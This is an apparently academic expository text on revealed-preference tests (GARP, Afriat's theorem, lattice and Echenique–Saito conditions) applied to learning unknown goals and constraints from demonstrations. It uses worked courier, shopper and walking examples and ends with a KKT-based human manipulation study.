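If the tester knows which way the limit moved, the test needs only a small change. Lim and Shumway assumed that technology never gets worse, so in their annual farm records they compared each year's choice only with choices from the same year or earlier. The proof above still works if the permitted set for each year consists of the choices made by the end of that year. If the courier's limit could only loosen between the tasks, the one remaining comparison is on task 2, where (4, 4) pays 16 and (2, 4) pays 14, so she passes. If the limit could only tighten, the remaining comparison is on task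 1, and she fails. Her original pair of loads fails in both cases.

Often the tester does not know the direction. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) proved a theorem for this case, as a step towards a result about rational inattention, a theory in which paying attention is costly. They supposed that one unknown cost function $g$ applies to every task but that each task has its own unknown cap $\gamma_k$, so that the person solves

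$$\max_x \; u_k(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x) \le \gamma_k .$$

For the courier, $g$ might measure how unsteady a load makes the bicycle, and $\gamma_k$ how much unsteadiness she accepts in that day's wind. The theorem has the same form as Afriat's theorem, a 1967 result for consumers with known budgets and unknown goals.

If $x_j$ would have scored higher than $x_k$ on task $k$, then the cost of $x_j$ must exceed task $k$'s cap. The person chose $x_j$ in task $j$, so task $j$ must have had the higher cap. The data contradict the model if these conclusions form a cycle. With the courier's original loads, task 1's cap would have to be both higher and lower than task 2's. In the variant, the other task's choice would have scored higher only on task 1, so the data fit the model if task 2 had the higher cap.

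Checking pairs of tasks will not find every circle. Suppose that tasks A, B and C pay (3, 2, 1), (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 3) euros per kilo for three kinds of goods, and that the courier takes loads of (3, 1, 4), (4, 3, 1) and (1, 4, 3) kilos. Each load pays 15 euros on its own task. B's load would have paid 19 on A, C's load 19 on B, and A's load 19 on C. The reverse comparisons all come to 14, so no two tasks conflict. But together the three tasks require B's cap to be above A's, C's above B's and A's above C's, which is impossible.

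### The inequalities and the recovered cost

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy turned the search for circles into a set of linear inequalities. Give each task two positive unknowns, a cost level $\bar g_k$ and a multiplier $\lambda_k$. The model fits exactly when some choice of these numbers satisfies

$$\bar g_s - \bar g_t - \lambda_t\big(u_t(x_s) - u_t(x_t)\big) \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every pair of tasks } s \text{ and } t .$$

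The multiplier $\lambda_t$ converts reward in task $t$ into units of cost. If $x_s$ would have had a higher reward on task $t$ than the actual choice, its cost must be higher by at least $\lambda_t$ times the difference in reward.

The rewards and demonstrations are known, so the only unknowns are the $\bar g$ and $\lambda$, and the inequalities are linear in them. A standard linear program can therefore find a solution or prove that none exists. Multiplying all the unknowns by the same positive number leaves the inequalities true, so the program can require each unknown to be at least 1 and then minimise their sum. For the courier's original loads, the inequalities are

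$$\bar g_2 - \bar g_1 \ge 4\lambda_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \bar g_1 - \bar g_2 \ge 4\lambda_2 .$$

Adding them gives $0 \ge 4(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)$, which no positive multipliers satisfy, so the program finds no solution. For the variant they become

$$\bar g_2 - \bar g_1 \ge 6\lambda_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \bar g_2 - \bar g_1 \le 2\lambda_2 ,$$

and the program returns cost levels of 1 and 7 with multipliers of 1 and 3.

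Any solution also yields a cost function that explains the data:

$$g(x) = \max_k \big\{\, \bar g_k + \lambda_k\big(u_k(x) - u_k(x_k)\big) \big\} .$$

The inequalities ensure that $g(x_k) = \bar g_k$, because at $x_k$ the $k$-th term equals $\bar g_k$ and no other term exceeds it. Now let task $k$'s cap be $\bar g_k$. Any option within the cap must keep the $k$-th term at or below $\bar g_k$, which means that it scores no more than $x_k$ on task $k$. So $x_k$ was the best permitted choice. In the courier's case,

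$$g(a, b) = \max\{\,3a + b - 9,\;\; 3a + 9b - 41\,\} .$$

Each kilo of parcels adds 3 to the cost. Each of the first 4 kilos of letters adds 1, and each kilo after that adds 9. The loads (2, 4) and (4, 4) cost 1 and 7, which are the caps for their tasks. Some loads cost less than zero, but adding the same constant to the cost function and to both caps would fix that without changing which loads she may carry.

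Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy justified letting the caps differ by writing that equal caps would make the recovered cost a constant function. That claim seems too strong. When all the $\bar g_k$ are equal, the inequalities reduce to the comparisons for a fixed constraint, and the recovered cost is the same at every demonstration but not elsewhere. For the courier's swapped loads, which passed, setting all four unknowns to 1 gives a cost whose cap encloses exactly the outer bound.

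### What the theorem assumes and cannot identify

The theorem treats options as lists of non-negative quantities. It assumes that the rewards and the cost are continuous, that neither falls as the quantities rise, and that a slightly better or slightly costlier option always exists close by. A person who maximises such a reward uses up the whole cap. This is reasonable for a courier who earns more with every extra gram, but not for a driver whose reward peaks at 110 kilometres an hour. Even without these assumptions, a circle in which every comparison is strict refutes the model, because the argument about caps did not use them. Ties are then less informative, since an option that scores the same as the chosen one might cost less.

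Separate caps make the hypothesis much easier to satisfy. If the courier took more of both goods on each successive trip for no reason, she would still pass the test regardless of what the tasks paid, because a higher cap could explain every increase. A tester who can measure the wind should check whether the caps vary with it. Without that measurement, a pass is weak evidence for the hypothesis.

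Some learners represent a constraint as a penalty that they subtract from the reward in every task. This is a stricter hypothesis because it amounts to setting every $\lambda_k$ to 1. In the variant, a shared cost with two caps explains the courier's loads, but a shared penalty does not, because the difference between her two cost levels would have to be at least 6 and at most 2. Lindner and colleagues proved that a shared penalty may not exist even when the rewards are known and all demonstrators are optimal under the same constraints. A penalty test's result also depends on the units of the reward. If the reward for task 2 were tripled, giving weights (3, 9), the courier's choices would fit a shared penalty perfectly. Kim and colleagues avoided this dependence on units in their multi-task method by scaling the learned constraint separately for each task.

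Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy warned that their test does not identify the true constraints. Whatever limits the person really had, the formula returns a cost from one narrow family, in which the constraints for different tasks differ only by a constant. Even within that family there are many solutions. For the courier, the cost levels 1 and 7 also work with a second multiplier of 6 instead of 3, which gives

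$$g(a, b) = \max\{\,3a + b - 9,\;\; 6a + 18b - 89\,\} .$$

Both functions explain both trips, but they differ on a load of 5 kilos of letters and no parcels. The first function assigns this load a value of 4 and the second assigns it 1, so under task 1's cap of 1, only the second allows it. A robot sent out in the same wind on a task that pays only for letters would have to choose between the functions, and the courier's data would not show which one to use.

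### How the tests can mislead

All these comparisons assume that the person could have chosen the other option. If only 2 kilos of parcels were waiting when task 1 began, the courier could not have taken (4, 2), and comparing her choice with it would count a shortage of parcels against her. The pattern of failures can help identify such cases. In *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, Varian (1990) suggested that if most of the more profitable choices date from later years, the firm probably could not have made them earlier. If most of the failures involve one firm, that firm may not have access to the others' technology.

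Recordings of movement have the opposite problem. Two drivers with different destinations could not have used each other's routes, so a test that compares only whole routes has nothing to compare, and the demonstrations pass automatically. When the constraint applies to places, the tester can instead check individual cells of the map, as in the example of the walk to the desk. Chou and colleagues counted a trajectory as an available alternative if it was possible given the vehicle's dynamics, its controls, and that task's start and goal.

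A wrong reward can reverse the test's result. If the tester had swapped the courier's two rates of pay, the courier's original loads would have appeared to earn 14 euros each and would have passed. Even an accurate price can be the wrong reward if people did not know it when they chose. Lim and Shumway pointed out that farmers commit most of their resources before they learn what the harvest will sell for, so they used the previous year's crop prices to estimate what farmers expected. An ICRL tester should likewise score a driver's route on the traffic she could have anticipated, not on a jam that formed after she set out.

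Dasgupta described how an overlooked detail can make a rational firm look erratic. A factory produces more at weekends because electricity is cheaper then. An observer who does not know about the discount sees different outputs at seemingly identical prices and records a violation of WAPM. Missing features of a constraint have a similar effect. If the courier's limit depends on the wind and the tester has no record of the wind, a stable rule will fail the test for a fixed constraint.

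Missing features can also hide a real failure. In the swapped version of the example, the courier passed by taking (4, 2) on task 1 for 14 euros. If a customer had offered a tip of 5 euros for the load (2, 4), that load would have paid 15, and a tester who didn't know about the tip would have passed her by mistake. But the tester should be wary of using unrecorded benefits to explain failures away. The courier's original loads would pass if the tester supposed that she valued each one at 4 euros more than it paid, for reasons of her own.

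## Testing for an unknown goal when the options are known

Often the tester knows what a person could have done but not what she wanted. A receipt lists prices and quantities, so an economist can work out what else the same money would have bought, but has to infer why the shopper chose as she did. The economist then tests whether any single reward function makes every purchase the best one the shopper could afford.

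Suppose apples cost 1 euro a kilo on Monday and pears cost 2. A shopper buys 2 kilos of apples and 4 of pears, or (2, 4). On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys (4, 2).

| Bundle (apples, pears) | Cost at Monday's prices (1, 2) | Cost at Tuesday's prices (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 4), bought on Monday | 10 | 8 |
| (4, 2), bought on Tuesday | 8 | 10 |

She spent 10 euros each day, and the other day's bundle would have cost 8. On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's bundle and spent the remaining 2 euros on more fruit. If more fruit is always better, she must strictly prefer (2, 4) to (4, 2). Tuesday's purchase implies the opposite, so no single ranking explains both purchases.

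### Direct and indirect revealed preference

Let $p^t$ be the prices on occasion $t$ and $x^t$ the bundle the person bought. Economists say that $x^t$ is directly revealed preferred to $x^s$ if $p^t \cdot x^t \ge p^t \cdot x^s$, meaning that she could have afforded $x^s$ when she bought $x^t$. The preference is strict if $x^s$ would have cost strictly less. If a chain of direct preferences leads from $x^t$ to $x^s$, then $x^t$ is indirectly revealed preferred to $x^s$. GARP requires that

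$$\text{if } x^t \text{ is revealed preferred to } x^s \text{, directly or indirectly, then } \; p^s \cdot x^s \le p^s \cdot x^t .$$

So, to be consistent, she cannot have bought $x^s$ when $x^t$ was strictly cheaper. The fruit purchases break this rule in one step. The survey *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) notes that with only two goods, any violation shows up in some pair of purchases. With three or more goods, a tester has to follow the chains.

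We can also treat the courier's three tasks from the previous section as purchases, with her rates of pay on A, B and C as the prices and her loads as the bundles bought.

| | A's bundle | B's bundle | C's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost at A's prices | 15 | 19 | 14 |
| Cost at B's prices | 14 | 15 | 19 |
| Cost at C's prices | 19 | 14 | 15 |

No two purchases conflict, but together they form a circle. The procedure for finding such circles has three steps:

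1. Build a comparison matrix with a 1 wherever the column's bundle costs no more than the bundle bought on the row's occasion, and a 0 elsewhere. Here A's row has a 1 for A and C, B's row for A and B, and C's row for B and C.
2. Fill in the indirect preferences with Warshall's algorithm. For each occasion $k$ in turn, whenever $i$ has a 1 for $k$ and $k$ has a 1 for $j$, give $i$ a 1 for $j$. Going through A adds a 1 from B to C, going through B adds one from C to A, and going through C adds one from A to B.
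3. Look for a 1 from $t$ to $s$ where $x^t$ would have cost strictly less than $x^s$ at $s$'s prices. A now has a 1 for B, but at B's prices A's bundle cost 14 and B's cost 15, so GARP fails.

*Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) credits Varian with introducing this use of Warshall's algorithm in 1982. The number of steps grows with the cube of the number of purchases, so a hundred purchases take about a million steps, which a laptop can do almost instantly. The test gives only a pass or a fail, but indices such as the CCEI measure how serious a failure is.

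### Afriat's theorem

It is easy to see that anyone who maximises a fixed goal satisfies GARP. Afriat's theorem adds the converse. For any finite set of purchases at fixed prices per unit, these three conditions are equivalent:

1. Some locally non-satiated utility function rationalises the purchases. Locally non-satiated means that close to every bundle there is another that the person likes strictly better.
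2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. The Afriat inequalities have a solution: there are numbers $U^t$ and $\lambda^t > 0$ such that

$$U^s - U^t \;\le\; \lambda^t\, p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t) \quad \text{for every pair of occasions } s \text{ and } t .$$

Local non-satiation rules out a person who is indifferent to everything and would therefore pass any test. Demuynck and Hjertstrand explain the numbers $U^t$ and $\lambda^t$ by supposing that the person has a smooth, concave utility function, one whose slope never increases. $U^t$ is her utility on occasion $t$, and $\lambda^t$ is what one more euro would have been worth to her. A concave function never rises above its tangent, and at the best affordable bundle the tangent's slope is $\lambda^t p^t$. These two facts give the inequalities, which for the fruit purchases are $U^2 - U^1 \le -2\lambda^1$ and $U^1 - U^2 \le -2\lambda^2$. Adding them gives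 $0 \le -2(\lambda^1 + \lambda^2)$, which is impossible because $\lambda^1$ and $\lambda^2$ are positive.

The hard part of the proof is getting from GARP to the inequalities. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, gives a short argument for data without ties. On at least one occasion, every other bundle must have cost more than the one bought. Otherwise one could always step from a purchase to another that would have cost less at the time, and in a finite dataset these steps would eventually form a cycle, which GARP rules out. With the purchase from that occasion set aside, the same argument gives a $U$ and a $\lambda$ for each of the rest. The purchase set aside then gets a $U$ low enough to satisfy the other purchases' inequalities and a $\lambda$ large enough to satisfy its own.

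Any solution yields a utility function that explains the data:

$$U(x) = \min_t \big\{\, U^t + \lambda^t\, p^t \cdot (x - x^t) \big\} .$$

This mirrors the formula for an unknown cost, with a minimum in place of the maximum, and it works for the same reason. The inequalities ensure that $U(x^t) = U^t$. For any bundle she could have afforded on occasion $t$, the $t$-th term is at most $U^t$, so no affordable bundle has higher utility than the one she bought.

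Suppose the shopper had instead bought (4, 2) on Monday and (2, 4) on Tuesday, for 8 euros each. Neither bundle was affordable on the other day, so GARP holds. Setting both $U$s to 0 and both $\lambda$s to 1 gives

$$U(a, b) = \min\{\, a + 2b - 8,\;\; 2a + b - 8 \,\} .$$

Many other functions fit equally well, so predictions for new prices are ranges. Krishnamurthy predicts a new choice by keeping every bundle that could be added to the data without violating GARP. If both fruits cost 1 euro a kilo and this shopper spends 6 euros, she should buy between 2 and 4 kilos of each. Buying 5 kilos of apples and 1 of pears, for instance, would violate GARP because she would be choosing that bundle over Monday's, even though it was cheaper on Monday.

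Krishnamurthy treats the theorem as a form of inverse reinforcement learning that checks whether any reward fits before estimating one. The prices in the theorem need not be money. In one of his examples, a radar divides its time among several drones, and the "price" of watching a drone is how precisely the radar can already predict its position.

### Why concavity adds nothing with linear budgets

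The utility function in the formula is a minimum of linear functions, so it is concave. If any locally non-satiated goal explains a set of purchases on linear budgets, a concave one does too. Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2012) describe this as one of the theorem's most surprising implications, since concavity sounds like a substantial claim. It implies, for example, that a person never likes a half-and-half mixture of two bundles less than both of them.

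To see why linear budgets cannot refute this, suppose a shopper strictly prefers both $y$ and $z$ to the mixture $m$ halfway between them. To directly reveal that she prefers $y$ to $m$, she has to buy $y$ when $m$ is cheaper. But $m$ costs the average of $y$ and $z$, so $z$ must be cheaper still, and her purchase also reveals that she prefers $y$ to $z$. Likewise, buying $z$ when $m$ is cheaper reveals that she prefers $z$ to $y$. The two purchases needed to reveal her dislike of mixtures therefore violate GARP.

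### Other budgets and finite menus

People rarely face fixed prices per unit outside a shop. Forges and Minelli, in *Afriat's Theorem for General Budget Sets*, extended the theorem to curved budgets. A continuous, increasing function $g^t$ describes the options on occasion $t$, where $g^t(x) \le 0$ means that $x$ was available and $g^t(x^t) = 0$ means that the person used the whole budget. Replacing $p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t)$ with $g^t(x^s)$ gives the new GARP, inequalities and utility function. Krishnamurthy points out that a tester can merge several known limits into one by letting $g^t$ be the maximum of their separate functions. The theorem therefore applies to packing a rucksack with a weight limit and a volume limit, provided the tester knows both.

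Concavity becomes testable when budgets are curved. Suppose apples cost 1 euro a kilo, but $b$ kilos of pears cost $0.4b^2$ euros because the stall charges more for each extra kilo. A shopper with 4 euros buys 4 kilos of apples. The next day the two fruits swap pricing rules, and she buys 4 kilos of pears. Each bundle would have cost 6.40 euros on the other day, so GARP holds and some utility function fits her choices. But no concave utility function can explain why she turned down 2 kilos of each on both days, when that bundle would have cost only 3.60 euros.

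The options on a finite menu may not involve quantities, as when a person chooses among three routes. For options of any kind, Dziewulski and colleagues give a condition called congruence, from a result Richter proved in 1966. To apply it, the tester must know every option the person would have accepted from each menu. An acceptable option is revealed preferred to everything else on its menu, and strictly preferred to the unacceptable options. Congruence rules out any cycle of revealed preferences that contains a strict one. It holds exactly when a single ranking puts the acceptable options at the top of every menu.

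A demonstration usually shows one choice, not everything the person would have accepted. If the tester treats the unchosen options as unacceptable, a person who likes two routes equally and alternates between them fails. If the tester allows any unchosen option to be equally good, nobody fails, because indifference can explain every choice. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a solution from Nishimura, Ok and Quah. The tester states in advance some comparisons that any reasonable goal must respect, such as preferring more money to less. The tester can then infer that the person strictly prefers her choice to any option that is worse, on those comparisons, than another option she passed over. This seems the most useful version for demonstrations, because the tester has to state which preferences the test assumes.

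### Stricter hypotheses about risk

A person's choices can fit a consistent ranking and still violate a narrower theory of choice. The most developed examples concern risk. Let a bundle now list the euros she receives in each of two states, such as heads and tails, and let the price for each state be what she pays for a euro in that state. Under expected utility theory, she maximises the probability-weighted average of some utility $u$ of money across the states.

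Polisson, Quah and Renou (2017), in *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty*, show that a single choice can refute expected utility. At prices (1, 2), a person buys the payoffs (1, 2) for 5 euros. If heads and tails are equally likely, she could have bought the same gamble as (2, 1) for 4 euros and had a euro left. Expected utility would therefore require $\tfrac12 u(1) + \tfrac12 u(2)$ to be strictly greater than itself. A GARP test would not reject this choice, because a single purchase always satisfies GARP.

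Their lattice method tests the theory on any number of choices. Suppose a person chose (2, 4), (6, 1) and (4, 3) from three budgets. The tester lists zero and every payoff that occurs, which gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, then forms a grid of all 36 pairs of these amounts. The tester then checks whether the six amounts can have increasing utilities that make each choice at least as good as every affordable pair on the grid, and strictly better than any pair that leaves money unspent. These conditions are linear inequalities. Polisson and colleagues work through this example with equal odds, where utilities of 0, 1, 4, 6, 8 and 9 satisfy all the conditions.

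Checking only the grid is enough because the tester can give any other amount the utility of the nearest grid amount below it. Rounding an affordable bundle down to the grid keeps it affordable and leaves its utility unchanged, so if no affordable bundle on the grid has higher utility than the choice, no affordable bundle off the grid does either. A further step in the proof makes the utility function continuous and strictly increasing.

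If the tester does not know what odds the person had in mind, buying (1, 2) at prices (1, 2) refutes nothing, since she may think tails more likely. Echenique and Saito (2015), in *Savage in the Market*, found the exact condition for this case, which economists call subjective expected utility. They assumed a concave $u$, meaning that the person is never attracted to risk for its own sake. If she holds some of each payoff and $u$ is smooth, her best choice satisfies

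$$\frac{\mu_1 u'(x_1)}{\mu_2 u'(x_2)} = \frac{p_1}{p_2} ,$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are her own probabilities and $u'$ is the value of one more euro, which never rises as she gets richer.

Suppose she buys (2, 1) at prices (3, 1), and later (4, 5) at prices (2, 1). The first time, she took more money in state 1 than in state 2 although it cost three times as much, so she must think state 1 is at least three times as likely. The second time, she took less in state 1 although it cost only twice as much, so she must think it is at most twice as likely. GARP does not detect this conflict, because the second bundle would have cost 17 euros on the first occasion, when she spent 7.

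Echenique and Saito's axiom applies this reasoning to longer lists. Take any list of pairs of payoffs, with the larger payoff first in each pair, such that every state appears as often in first place as in second, and so does every occasion. The unknown probabilities then cancel, and the price ratios, first over second, must multiply to at most 1:

$$\prod_i \frac{p(\text{larger payoff in pair } i)}{p(\text{smaller payoff in pair } i)} \;\le\; 1 .$$

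In the example, the pairs are 2 over 1 and 5 over 4, and the product is $\tfrac31 \times \tfrac12 = 1.5$. A list can be any length, but a linear program can check all lists at once, as Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality*. The paper proposes such tests for evaluating language models.

Echenique (2019), in *New developments in revealed preference theory*, stresses that this is a joint test of the theory and of risk aversion. The two purchases above satisfy the lattice conditions if state 1 is three times as likely as state 2 and payoffs of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 5 have utilities of 0, 1, 2, 3.9 and 4. Some increasing utility function therefore explains them, though no concave one does. When the odds are unknown, the lattice method has to search over them too. With two states, Polisson and colleagues suggest trying each probability to two decimal places, which takes at most 99 linear tests.

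| Test | What the tester must know | What a failure rejects |
|---|---|---|
| GARP | The budgets | Every locally non-satiated goal |
| Richter's congruence condition | The menus and all acceptable choices | Every fixed ranking |
| Lattice method, known odds | The budgets and the odds | Expected utility with any increasing utility of money |
| Lattice method, unknown odds | The budgets | The same, for every fixed set of odds |
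| Echenique and Saito's axiom | The budgets | Subjective expected utility combined with risk aversion |

Each condition is necessary and sufficient, so, as Andrews points out, if a dataset passes, no other test on the same choices could reject the hypothesis.

### Limits the tester cannot see

Like the tests for an unknown constraint, these can go wrong when the tester counts an option that was not open to the person, and a private limit can close an option without leaving a trace in the record. A commuter's record shows three days:

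| Day | Options on the record | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bicycle, bus | Bicycle |
| 2 | Bus, taxi | Bus |
| 3 | Bicycle, taxi | Taxi |

If she is never indifferent between two options, her recorded choices imply that she ranks the bicycle above the bus, the bus above the taxi and the taxi above the bicycle, so they fail the test. In fact, she always prefers the bicycle to the bus and the bus to the taxi. On day 3 she had taken a medicine that makes her drowsy, and she has a rule against cycling after taking it. The taxi was her only permitted option, so choosing it revealed nothing about her ranking.

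Striking the bicycle from day 3 removes the violation. We could also remove it by striking the bus from day 1, which would make the bus her favourite, or the taxi from day 2, which would make the taxi her favourite. Her choices don't show which correction is right.

The false alarm depends on her limit changing from day to day. If the limit had ruled out cycling every day, she would have taken the bus, the bus and the taxi, and passed the test, because an option that is never chosen can't be part of a circle. *Essential Data, Budget Sets and Rationalization* (Forges and Iehlé, 2012) gives the general reason, which is that the test depends only on which of the chosen bundles were feasible on each occasion. But a learner that built a ranking from these choices would put cycling last, wrongly treating the rule against it as a dislike.

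With budgets, even a fixed limit can produce a false violation. Suppose the shopper who bought (2, 4) and (4, 2) can carry only 6 kilos and cares only about the total weight of fruit. Then both purchases were the best she could make. She could have saved 2 euros each day by buying the other bundle, but she couldn't have carried any more fruit bought with the savings. The saving still counts as a strict preference under GARP, which assumes that she could always have used a little more fruit.

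Dziewulski and colleagues give a similar example with goods that come only in whole units. A person buys one unit of the first good at prices (3, 2) and one of the second at prices (2, 3). She violates GARP, although she wants as many units as possible and could never afford two. In both examples, the person must be exactly indifferent between the two bundles. If she had valued the leftover money for something else, she would have bought the cheaper bundle and the violation would not have arisen. A tester should therefore ask whether the money or time a person appears to have wasted was of any use to her.

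Private limits may be common in real choices. In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021) studied households' choices of car insurance deductible, the amount of a claim they would pay themselves. The researchers knew every deductible on offer but not which ones each household had considered. A household might have ruled out high deductibles because it had no savings to cover one. Under the researchers' expected utility model, the choices of more than three in four households could be explained only if they had considered just some of the deductibles on offer.

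That result assumes that each household chose from at least a known minimum number of deductibles, greater than one. If every household could have had only one option, any choice would be consistent with any preference. Similarly, secret limits that could change from day to day would fit any choices the commuter made. Models of limited attention avoid this problem by restricting which options a person can overlook. For a private rule, the tester can ask the commuter in advance when she refuses to cycle, record the days on which she takes the medicine, and remove the bicycle from her options on those days only.

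## Testing movements and other behaviour that unfolds over time

Picking a courier's load is a single choice, but walking across a room involves many small choices, and each step changes which steps are possible next. To test movements, a tester can treat a person's whole policy as a single option and compare it with the policies she followed in other tasks. Alternatively, the tester can check, for each trajectory, whether a small change to it would have served her goal better.

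### Comparing how often people visit each state

Comparing whole policies starts from their visit frequencies. These are the expected number of times a policy $\pi$ takes each action $a$ in each state $s$, with later visits discounted:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}[s_t = s,\, a_t = a]\Big] .$$

Multiplying each frequency by the reward for that state and action, and adding up, gives the policy's expected return. Return is therefore linear in the visit frequencies, just as profit is linear in a production plan, and the pairwise test for a fixed constraint carries over. If a person follows policy $\pi_k$ in task $k$, some fixed constraint explains her behaviour exactly when

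$$\sum_{s,a} \rho_{\pi_k}(s,a)\, r_k(s,a) \;\ge\; \sum_{s,a} \rho_{\pi_j}(s,a)\, r_k(s,a) \quad \text{for every pair of tasks } j \text{ and } k .$$

The expected cost in a soft constraint is linear in the same frequencies, so the test covers soft constraints as well as hard ones.

The comparison is fair only if she could have followed $\pi_j$ in task $k$ and produced the same frequencies there. That requires the two tasks to share their dynamics and starting points. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues impose a similar condition when they add up experts' visits over several tasks (*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, 2025).

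Suppose the courier starts every four-hour shift at the same depot. On weekdays she earns 14 euros an hour in the city centre and 10 at the harbour. Her weekday shifts average 1 hour in the centre and 3 at the harbour, which earns her 44 euros. At weekends, when the rates are different, she averages 3 hours in the centre and 1 at the harbour. That routine would have earned her 52 euros at weekday rates. If traffic is the same on both kinds of day, no fixed limit on how she spends a shift can explain her weekday choices.

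A tester has only a sample of runs, but can score the recorded weekend shifts at weekday rates and take the mean, without estimating each frequency separately. The error then depends on how much the takings vary between shifts, not on the number of states.

That error can still be large. Suppose the weekday routine earns 1 euro more on average than the weekend routine at weekday rates, and that takings vary between shifts with a standard deviation of 5 euros. With ten recorded shifts of each kind, the averages come out in the wrong order about a third of the time, which looks like a violation. With 100 of each, this falls to about 8% of the time. If she follows the same routine on both kinds of day, the true returns are equal, and the averages show a violation half the time no matter how many shifts the tester records. Chance can also hide real violations. Since the test makes many such comparisons,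 the tester has to choose a significance level for the whole set.

A more basic difficulty is that people rarely start different tasks from the same place. If the constraint is hard, the tester can compare the rest of two trips from any state that both passed through, because the person could have switched from one trip to the other there. But the recorded positions and speeds of two trips almost never match exactly.

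### The conditions for a trajectory that small changes cannot improve

Comparing a trajectory with small changes to itself avoids the need for shared states. Let $\xi$ be a trajectory, including all its states and actions, and suppose the person solves

$$\min_\xi \; c(\xi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(\xi) = 0, \quad g(\xi) \le 0, \quad g_\theta(\xi) \le 0 .$$

Here $c$ is a known cost, such as path length, and is equivalent to a negative reward. The equations $h$ encode the dynamics, the start and the goal, and $g$ encodes known limits such as the range of a joint. The tester chooses a family of possible constraints, such as boxes of any size and position, and $\theta$ specifies which member of the family the unknown constraint $g_\theta$ is.

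If $\xi$ is a local optimum, then under standard regularity conditions there are multipliers $\lambda$, $\lambda_\theta$ and $\nu$ that satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. In addition to requiring that $\xi$ obey all the limits, these are, much as *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) sets them out:

$$\nabla c(\xi) + \lambda^\top \nabla g(\xi) + \lambda_\theta^\top \nabla g_\theta(\xi) + \nu^\top \nabla h(\xi) = 0 \qquad \text{(stationarity)}$$

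$$\lambda \odot g(\xi) = 0, \quad \lambda_\theta \odot g_\theta(\xi) = 0 \qquad \text{(complementary slackness)}$$

$$\lambda \ge 0, \quad \lambda_\theta \ge 0 \qquad \text{(sign conditions)}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. We can think of each multiplier as the force with which a limit pushes back. Stationarity requires these forces to balance the pull of the goal. Complementary slackness allows a limit to push only where the trajectory touches it, and the sign conditions require any push to be directed out of the forbidden region.

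The woman who walks to her desk by way of the window gives a small example, with invented numbers. The door is at (0, 0) and the desk at (4, 0), in metres, and the recording has one point in between, at (2, 1). Her cost is the sum of the squared lengths of her two steps. Its gradient at the middle point is (0, 4), so she could have reduced her cost by walking closer to the straight line. A constraint can account for the detour in some families but not in others:

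- If the family is "stay at or above some height $b$", then $g_\theta = b - y$, with gradient (0, −1). Setting $b = 1$ and $\lambda_\theta = 4$ satisfies every condition.
- If the family is "stay at or below some height $b$", the gradient is (0, 1). Balancing the forces would take a multiplier of −4, which the sign condition forbids.
- If the family contains only limits on the horizontal position, they push sideways and cannot balance a vertical pull.

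The residual is whatever remains on the left-hand side of the stationarity equation. In the last two families, the smallest possible residual has length 4. If the smallest residual over all $\theta$ and all multipliers is above zero, no constraint in the family makes the trajectory optimal, provided the cost, the dynamics and the recording are right. With several demonstrations, each has its own multipliers but all share one $\theta$, which gives the test most of its power to rule out a family.

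A residual of zero does not show that a path is optimal. Suppose a board with no thickness lies along the line $y = 1$ from $x = 1$ to $x = 3$, and the woman walks along its upper side. The board prevents any small change that would improve her path, so the residual is zero. But the straight path to the desk passes a metre clear of the board and has a cost of 8, while hers has a cost of 10. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) gives a similar example, in which a line explains demonstrations that actually went around a box. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so meeting them does not establish even a local optimum. They guarantee a global optimum only when the problem is convex, as it is with linear dynamics, linear limits and a convex cost.

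### Three people and a jointed object

The most direct application of these conditions to human movement is *Constrained Inverse Optimal Control with Application to a Human Manipulation Task* (Menner, Worsnop and Zeilinger, 2019). Each of three participants held one end of an object made of three light wooden links and a cardboard handle, while a robot held the other. After the robot moved the object and stopped, the participant had to bring two of the object's joints to target angles marked on the links. Each participant made 15 of these corrections, and motion-capture sensors recorded the arm and the object.

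The researchers assumed a cost function that is a weighted sum of squared distance from the target angles and squared effort, with unknown weights. They made the effort weights on the four arm joints sum to 1, because every movement would be optimal if all the weights were zero.

They did not know what limits the people had, so they built candidates from the data. For each person, they took the convex hull of the recorded points and treated every face of it as a possible limit on the angle, velocity or acceleration of a joint. Some recorded point touches each face by construction, so touching a candidate is no evidence that it is a real limit. The evidence comes from the multipliers. The researchers added up each candidate's multiplier $\lambda_{i,j}$ over the time steps,

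$$\Lambda_j = \sum_i \lambda_{i,j} ,$$

and kept candidate $j$ if the total was at least 0.001. If $\Lambda_j$ is zero, the movement would have been the same without that limit. In a simulated pendulum whose motor could not exceed 5 newton-metres in either direction, the method identified the upper limit from stretches in which the motor reached it. It did not report a lower limit, which the motor never reached.

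Recorded data almost never satisfy the KKT conditions exactly, so the researchers minimised the squared length of the stationarity residual while enforcing complementary slackness and the sign conditions on the multipliers. This relaxed problem always has a solution, so solving it cannot reject anything by itself. To judge the result, they fitted the model to 14 of a person's 15 movements and predicted the remaining one, leaving out each movement in turn.

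| Person | $\Lambda$, shoulder angle | $\Lambda$, shoulder velocity | $\Lambda$, shoulder acceleration | Largest elbow $\Lambda$ | Error without limits | Error with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.8 | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.0009 | 0.96° | 0.78° |
| 2 | 11.5 | 0.278 | 0.022 | 0.0007 | 3.26° | 2.45° |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.436 | 0.105 | 0.0003 | 1.87° | 1.56° |

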